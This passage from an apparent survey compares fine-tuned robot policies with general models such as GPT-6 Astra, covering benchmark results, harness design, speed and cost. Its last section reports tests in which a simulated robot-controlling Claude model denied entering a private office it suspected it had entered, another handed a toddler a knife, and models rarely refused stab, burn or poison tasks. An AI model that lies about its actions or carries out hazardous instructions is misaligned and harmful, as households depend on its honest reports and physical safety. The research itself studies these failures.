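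The event tests whole robots, so a good score could come from better hands or a manually written program as easily as from a better VLA. Researchers need controlled comparisons, like those in the π0.5 and π0.7 papers, to attribute success to fine-tuning.

### How well studies support claims of transfer

In a survey of work up to November 2026, He and Xu examined how common such controls are. For 185 of the papers, they graded one central claim that something learned in one setting had helped in another.

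| What the study provided | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A comparison that isolated what was transferred | 145 | 78% |
| Such a comparison and a measure of how much results varied | 15 | 8% |
| A result that an independent group had replicated | 0 | 0% |

A comparison isolates the effect of what was transferred if it changes only that, as when Black and colleagues removed the web data from π0.5's training. Most of the papers made such a comparison, so the field is better at controlled comparison than its promotional videos might suggest. The second figure is more worrying because, without a measure of variation, a reader cannot tell whether a ten-point gain would persist if the model were trained again or tested on another day.

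He and Xu selected the papers for their relevance, so the percentages do not describe robotics as a whole. They stopped grading in July 2026, before the release of Gemini Robotics 2.5. Replications are lacking partly because of cost, since repeating the π0.5 trials would mean taking similar robots into new homes and scoring them by the same rules. Other groups have tested π0.5 on their own robots, but after fine-tuning it for different tasks, so their results neither confirm nor refute the home trials. Gemini Robotics 2.5 is even harder for outsiders to check because Google offers it only to its robotics partners.

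## General models with no robot training

A general model is a large multimodal model, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, that controls a robot without having been fine-tuned on robot data to do so. It keeps what it learned in pretraining, including knowledge that fine-tuning tends to erode, but it has not been trained to move the robot. Comparing it with fine-tuned policies therefore helps to show which abilities fine-tuning adds and which it weakens.

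The comparison does not isolate the effect of fine-tuning. Astra is probably much larger than the backbones of most VLAs, so a win for Astra may be due more to its size than to any harm from fine-tuning. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also point out in *A Glimpse of Training VLMs as Foundation Models for Robotic Manipulation* that OpenAI has disclosed little about how it trained Astra. The training data may have included robot recordings.

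### From choosing skills to moving the arm

SayCan, a Google system from 2022, used a language model to choose from a fixed list of skills. For each skill, the system multiplied the probability the language model gave it by a learned estimate of the robot's chance of completing it from its current position. Suppose someone has spilled a drink, and the model gives "pick up the sponge" 0.6 and "go to the sink" 0.3. If the sponge is out of reach, the estimated chance of success might be 0.1 for picking it up and 0.9 for going to the sink. The products are 0.06 and 0.27, so the robot goes to the sink first.

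Code as Policies, from the same year, had a language model write short programs that called ready-made functions for finding objects and moving the arm. In both systems, the language model determined what should happen, and a trained policy or a scripted skill carried it out. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also describes an early attempt to remove this division, in which researchers in 2024 had GPT-4 write whole gripper trajectories. GPT-4 still needed separate vision models to find the objects.

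In Anthropic's *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), several general models from shortly before GPT-6 controlled a simulated arm on tasks from LIBERO, such as putting a plate on the stove. After each small movement, the model received new images and readings from the gripper's force sensors. The best model completed 5.5% of attempts and many completed none, whereas VLAs fine-tuned on LIBERO often exceed 97%. Newer models were better at reaching and grasping the right object, but they rarely finished the task.

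One simple tool let the model move a red X over the gripper camera's image and ask which object was there and how far away it was. On a set of ten tasks, this raised Claude Mythos Preview's success rate from 6% to 32%. Depth maps and coloured outlines of the objects made little difference, so the models seem to have lacked precise positions more than visual information.

### Images in, commands out

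The software that connects a general model to a robot is called a harness. It decides what the model sees, which commands it can give and how the robot carries them out. Zhang and colleagues tested Astra on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. Each turn in their harness has four steps:

1. The model receives images from three cameras, the positions of the arms, and a text record of the attempt so far.
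2. It gives a target position, orientation and gripper opening for one or both arms.
3. Conventional software, with no learned parts, plans a path to the target and moves the arms along it.
4. The model receives new images and a report of how far the gripper ended up from the target.

To pick up a mug, the model might place the open gripper above it, look again, correct the position by a centimetre and then move down. Yao, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench*, also gave Astra a routine for checking its grasp. Astra closes the gripper while the arm is still, lifts it by 1 cm and looks to see whether the object has moved with it. Fine-tuned policies often get stuck at this point.

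### Astra against 40 trained policies

Zhang and colleagues ran Astra 50 times on each RoboDojo task and compared the results with the public scores of 40 trained policies. Astra came first. The table shows the share of tasks fully completed by Astra, by the best trained policy overall (a VLA called DM0.5) and by π0.5.

| Group of tasks | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | 30.5% | 11.0% | 8.2% |
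| Open | 31.0% | 2.1% | 1.7% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% | 4.6% |
| Long-horizon | 8.3% | 19.5% | 14.7% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% | 5.5% |
| Average | 22.5% | 19.3% | 6.9% |

Astra's lead comes entirely from the first two groups. The differences between individual tasks are even larger. Astra succeeded in 60% of attempts at arranging digits into the largest possible number, where no trained policy exceeded 5%. It succeeded in only 2% of attempts at building a tower, where the best trained policy reached 79%. In a task based on mahjong, Astra could pick out the tile that matched the opponent's move but never completed the task. One VLA completed it in 90% of attempts.

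Two other general models scored 0.9% (GPT-5.5) and 1.9% (DeepSeek-Flash) in the same harness, so Astra's result does not represent general models as a class. Astra also had some help that the trained policies lacked, because its prompt described each task and how it would be scored.

*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) cites NVIDIA's Astranomy study as another case in which Astra beat leading VLAs at manipulation.

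### How much depends on the harness

In *JustRUA*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) suspected that much of Astra's clumsiness came from the RoboDojo harness. They changed one part at a time and kept the changes that helped. The table shows partial-credit scores on 111 attempts covering all 42 tasks. The costs are minimum estimates of what OpenAI would charge per attempt.

| Change, added to those above it | Score | Cost |
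|---|---|---|
| Original harness | 29.7 | not given |
| The model keeps every image from the attempt, not just the last two sets | 34.7 | $3.76 |
| The arm stops after at most 0.8 seconds so that the model can look again | 38.0 | $4.94 |
| The model receives readings from the gripper | 39.8 | $5.51 |
| The model receives distances estimated from the camera images | 42.4 | $7.74 |
| The model can run code to compute 3D positions, with no limit on the number of decisions | 50.3 | $12.53 |

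Stopping the arm early helped because the path planner sometimes produced a wild movement, which the original harness carried out in full before the model saw anything. In a set of 42 attempts, depth images reduced the number of times the gripper closed on nothing from 41 to 16, even though the estimated distances could be wrong by tens of centimetres. Raising the reasoning setting from medium to high did not improve the score, which was 38.0 at medium and 37.4 at high.

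The final success rate was 43.3%, almost twice the original 22.5%, with the same model and no robot training. The size of the gain is uncertain because Wang and colleagues chose the changes using the same 111 attempts they used to calculate the score. Scores for groups of tasks also varied a lot. The precision score rose from 12.7 to 25.0, about level with DM0.5, after the first two changes, then fell to 19.7 when they added the gripper readings. Still, a gain of about 20 points is hard to attribute to chance, so the original RoboDojo result understated what Astra can do.

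Memory depends heavily on the harness too. *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (Jedlicki, Sethi and Yang, 2026) tested Astra on RoboMME, which has 16 simulated tasks that a robot cannot do from the current image alone. The robot may have to count its own movements, or remember which container hides a cube. The harness kept a regular sample of images from the whole attempt. Astra succeeded in 92.1% of 800 attempts, while the best policy on the leaderboard, which had trained on demonstrations of these tasks, succeeded in 60.8%. Most fine-tuned policies receive only the latest images, so few could use such a long history.

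Two of the 16 tasks accounted for 46 of Astra's 63 failures. In one, the robot had to press a button just as a moving cube reached a target. Astra often touched the button by accident while getting into position, or pressed it too late. In the other, it pushed a cube to the right place but ended the attempt without opening the gripper, which the simulator required. Opening a gripper is easy, so the failures on the second task are weak evidence of how well Astra can control an arm.

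### Why the studies disagree

The results vary with the task and with how the comparison policy was trained, so they can look contradictory if they aren't sorted by both. Most of the rows below come from *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), a study by the robot company Galbot.

| Test | Astra alone | Trained policy | Policy's training on the tested tasks |
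|---|---|---|---|
| RoboLab: mostly picking up and placing objects with one arm | 98% | 36% (π0.5) | None |
| RoboMME: tasks that need memory | 92.1% | 60.8% (best on leaderboard) | 1,587 demonstrations |
| EBench: household, shop and factory tasks | 46.7% | 41.4% (π0.5), 55.3% (best) | 6,600 demonstrations |
| Ten RoboDojo tasks, most with low π0.5 scores | 26% | 15.7% (π0.5) | Fine-tuned on RoboDojo |
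| Ten tasks with multi-fingered hands (partial credit) | 16.6% | 44.2% (π0.5) | 1,000 demonstrations |

Astra does best when the movements are simple and the hard part is knowing what to move and where. Its advantage is largest when the other policy has no demonstrations of the task. Trained policies do better when demonstrations have been recorded and success depends on contact, such as fitting a slice of bread into a slot with robot fingers.

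EBench shows the same split within one test. Astra completed 73.2% of the short tasks, more than any of the eight trained policies that Yao and colleagues compared it with, but only 27.3% of the long tasks and 11.3% of those that needed high precision. However, its success rate varied less than that of any trained policy across unseen objects, new backgrounds and reworded instructions. Astra is therefore strong at visual and semantic generalisation but weak at producing the movements.

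*Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested this weakness with tasks that were easy to understand but required the arm to turn and move in a coordinated way. Astra succeeded in 11.1% of attempts.

Navigation suits Astra much better, because each command is a turn, a step or a stop. In Galbot's tests, Astra followed 92% of RxR instructions and found 82% of objects in scanned houses, though it often took a long detour to reach them. The best fine-tuned model in the earlier comparison reached 75.1% on the continuous version of RxR. Galbot used only 50 routes, so the 95% interval for Astra's RxR score runs from 81% to 97%, and the routes and settings may differ from those in the earlier comparison. But nothing in these results suggests that a navigation model needs robot training to follow directions well.

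### Real arms

Results on real robots are lower and come from few attempts. Zhou and colleagues report that Astra reliably picked up and placed simple objects, but failed some tasks every time and succeeded in only 40% of attempts overall. It sometimes chose unsafe grips. Zhang and colleagues used simulation for their main comparison partly because Astra's movements had damaged equipment in their own trials.

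The least favourable result comes from a pilot study in *VICTR* (Macesanu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). VICTR is a version of π0.5 that receives a short segment of a demonstration along with the current images. A second network estimates the robot's progress, and the software picks the segment that shows the same stage of the task. On eight tasks absent from its training data, VICTR succeeded in about 24% of attempts, compared with 6% for an ordinary fine-tuned π0.5.

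Macesanu and colleagues then let Astra control the same robot on the easiest and the hardest task in their set, with five attempts at each. Given the same ten demonstrations, it put a square block on a peg once and never finished sorting items into containers. It always identified the right objects, and when it knocked the peg aside it noticed and reached further, but its grips, heights and distances were often wrong. The pilot, with two tasks and ten attempts, is too small to rank Astra against VICTR's average over eight tasks, but it suggests that Astra's weakness in precise movement isn't just a product of simulators.

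Demonstrations helped Astra very little. On the peg task, its success rate was 20% with or without them. Zhang and colleagues found no overall benefit in 340 matched pairs of attempts, and in the JustRUA experiments a visual demonstration raised the score only from 38.0 to 39.9. Macesanu and colleagues suggest that Astra can already work out what an unfamiliar task requires, so a record of its own failed attempts might help it more than a demonstration.

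### Speed and cost

Nearly all the simulators pause while Astra computes its next command, so their success rates don't reflect how slow it is. In the RoboMME tests, each call to the model took 18.3 seconds and an attempt needed 9.5 calls on average, which adds up to almost three minutes of waiting to move a few cubes. If a robot had to wait that long for each of 20 items when clearing a breakfast table, it would stand still for about an hour in total. π0.5 takes a tenth of a second to compute nearly three seconds of movement.

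The waiting matters less for a stationary object, such as a mug on a table, than for anything that moves or can fall over. When Galbot had Astra plan every movement of a walking humanoid, 30 seconds of walking took 250 calls of about 40 seconds each, or nearly three hours. The robot did not reach the goal in any of its five attempts.

An attempt cost $0.39 on average in RoboMME and at least $12.53 with the best JustRUA harness, more than 30 times as much. The harness resends the attempt's history at every decision, so long tasks with many images are particularly expensive. At current prices, the families who would benefit most from a robot that can handle unusual requests may therefore have to pay the most for each one.

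### Dishes and laundry

Controlling a humanoid also involves walking and using two hands. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports that Astra, after receiving examples, succeeded in 111 of 126 scored attempts in *SIMPLE*, a simulated test with a Unitree G1 humanoid. The attempts cover four full tasks and part of a fifth, with actions such as bending to pick up an object and passing it between hands.

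Household work was harder. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) introduced AA-Robotics-Sim, a test of ten tasks on a simulated G1 with three-fingered hands. Each model gets five practice attempts per task and carries forward only the notes and code it wrote. It then makes ten scored attempts, each in a new room with different lighting, layout and details.

GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer version of the model, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. GPT-6.2 Astra made no mistakes when playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus, or fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor. Every model reached the goal in every navigation attempt.

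But in 90 attempts, each with one dish already on a table, the models between them got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack. None got any laundry into the washing machine. The conveyor result shows that Astra can be precise when it has practised and can save working code, so precision alone probably doesn't explain the difference. Holding a plate or a crumpled shirt in robot fingers while walking and reaching into a machine may be the harder part.

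Fine-tuned policies have a clear advantage on this kind of chore, judging by the real-robot trials of π0.5 and π0.7 with dishes and laundry. The comparison is rough because those robots had simpler grippers and one moved on wheels.

### General models that direct other controllers

If general models are good at deciding what to do and trained policies are good at controlling movement, it makes sense to combine them. Hi Robot already uses a fine-tuned planning model to direct a VLA, and in the car-plant trials Google DeepMind paired its VLA, Gemini Robotics 2.5, with a separate planning model. The Astra studies connect a general model to a policy without changing either.

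In Galbot's version, π0.5 generates the next 50 movements, and Astra either lets the robot carry out the first few or replaces them with a short correction. On the ten RoboDojo tasks, this raised the success rate from 26% for Astra alone to 48%, and 86% of the movements still came from π0.5. On RoboLab, however, the combination scored 92%, slightly below Astra alone. π0.5 had no training on those tasks, so the movements it generated were often not useful.

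Yao and colleagues instead let Astra hand over control for a chosen number of steps. The table shows success rates on EBench with π0.5 and with InternW0-Δ, a world action model.

| Policy | Policy alone | Astra with the policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7% |
| π0.5 | 41.4% | 53.0% |
| InternW0-Δ | 49.2% | 56.0% |

Both combinations outperformed each of their components and used less than half as many tokens per success as Astra alone. The better combination did only about as well as the strongest trained policy in the comparison (55.3%). Choosing the better component for each task would have outperformed both combinations. Astra often called the policy on tasks where that policy rarely succeeded, and often dropped an object when it took back control. The policy always received the whole task as its instruction, rather than the single step Astra wanted done. Better harnesses could probably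 fix some of these problems. Tasks that need high precision remained hard because neither component could do them.

General models seem to have only recently become able to direct a robot policy well. When Berman and colleagues had earlier models supervise a VLA on familiar LIBERO tasks, every combination did worse than the VLA alone. Claude Mythos Preview overruled the VLA too often. But it succeeded in a significant share of attempts at three new tasks that the VLA never completed by itself.

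*HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) drops the VLA and gives Astra a short list of fixed skills, much as SayCan did: walking to a place, picking up, putting down, opening a drawer, and taking something out of it. The system ran on a real G1 in a kitchen it had not seen before. The robot first explored the room, and Astra used its camera images and laser scans to build a 3D model of the kitchen, so its plans could take account of objects that were out of view.

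In one demonstration, a person asked the robot to gather the coffee bags and throw away the milk and juice cartons that had gone bad. In another, a person said "I forgot my medicine, can you get it for me?", and the robot used its stored images to find the right drawer. These are some of the closest examples so far to "clean up after breakfast", since the robot had to work out the objects and the order of steps from a vague sentence. But they are only two demonstrations, without success rates. A robot limited to five skills also could not wipe the table, even if it understood that the table needed wiping.

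### Fine-tuning a VLM to work like Astra

Guo and colleagues tried to get some of Astra's flexibility from a much smaller model, nanoAstra. They made it by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B, an open VLM with 9 billion parameters, on 5,310 hours of recordings from robots and hand-held grippers.

Most VLAs learn to predict dozens of tiny movements a second. For nanoAstra, a program cut each recording wherever the gripper opened or closed, or the arm paused or sharply changed direction. It rewrote each piece as a short command, such as "move x +5.0" (in centimetres) or "gripper open", with a sentence about the robot's immediate goal. The VLM learned to write these steps as ordinary text, so it needed no action expert.

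Ordinary next-token training treats all wrong digits alike, although an error of 10 cm is much worse than one of 1 mm. Guo and colleagues therefore added a loss for each number:

ℓ = Σⱼ wⱼ Σᵥ pⱼ(v) |v − dⱼ|

Here dⱼ is the correct digit in place j, pⱼ(v) is the probability the model gives to digit v there, and wⱼ is a weight that grows tenfold with each place to the left. For a correct value of 12.5, the weights are about 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. A model that is certain of 13.5 has a loss of 0.09, and one that is certain of 22.5 has a loss of 0.90. A separate term penalises a wrong sign.

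Two measures were meant to protect the model's other abilities. Every robot example included a fixed prompt describing the robot and its commands, to tie the new behaviour to that prompt. Image questions and similar examples made up 37% of the training text.

On 50 simulated tasks from RoboTwin 2.0, nanoAstra succeeded in 17.8% of attempts with no training in that simulator, compared with 10.8% for the best VLA tested and 1.4% for π0.5. Qwen3.5-9B, the model nanoAstra was fine-tuned from, succeeded in 3.2%, or 8.2% when it could reason at length before each answer. Comparing nanoAstra with Qwen3.5-9B is a better measure of what robot fine-tuning adds than any comparison with Astra, because the two models use the same network.

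Robot training also lowered accuracy from 58.6% to 53.1% on MMMU, a test of general knowledge with images, and from 47.3% to 41.0% on ERQA, which tests reasoning about robot scenes. Accuracy on questions about flat images barely changed. These losses are small compared with the collapse in question-answering that other studies found after robot training. Guo and colleagues changed the data format, the prompt and the training mixture together, so it is unclear which of them limited the losses.

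nanoAstra is fast enough for a robot to keep moving. On one data-centre graphics card it wrote each reply in 1.7 seconds, less time than the robot took to carry it out. But it is far from matching the original. On RoboDojo's open tasks it succeeded in 4.75% of attempts, and Astra succeeded in 31%.

### Safe in text, less safe on a robot

One reason to prefer a general model is that its developers have already trained it to be honest and to avoid harm. Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested whether this training carries over to robots. They gave five Claude models six everyday situations, first as written scenarios and then with each model controlling a simulated robot.

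The models nearly always behaved well in text, but they behaved much worse on the robot and often misunderstood their surroundings. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100, although it knew or suspected that it had. The researchers designed the situations to bring out failures, so the figures don't predict how often a robot would behave in these ways in a home.

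The two failures probably need different remedies. Better perception might stop a robot from handing over the knife. But a model that suspects it entered the office, and then denies entering it, has already perceived enough to answer honestly. A family would depend on honest answers when asking the robot whether the pan is clean or the stove is off.

Models did not reliably refuse openly dangerous instructions either. In RoboHarm, a test on real two-armed robots, researchers gave GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and a VLA five hazardous tasks. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports 22 explicit refusals in 300 trials, 20 of them from one model on one task.
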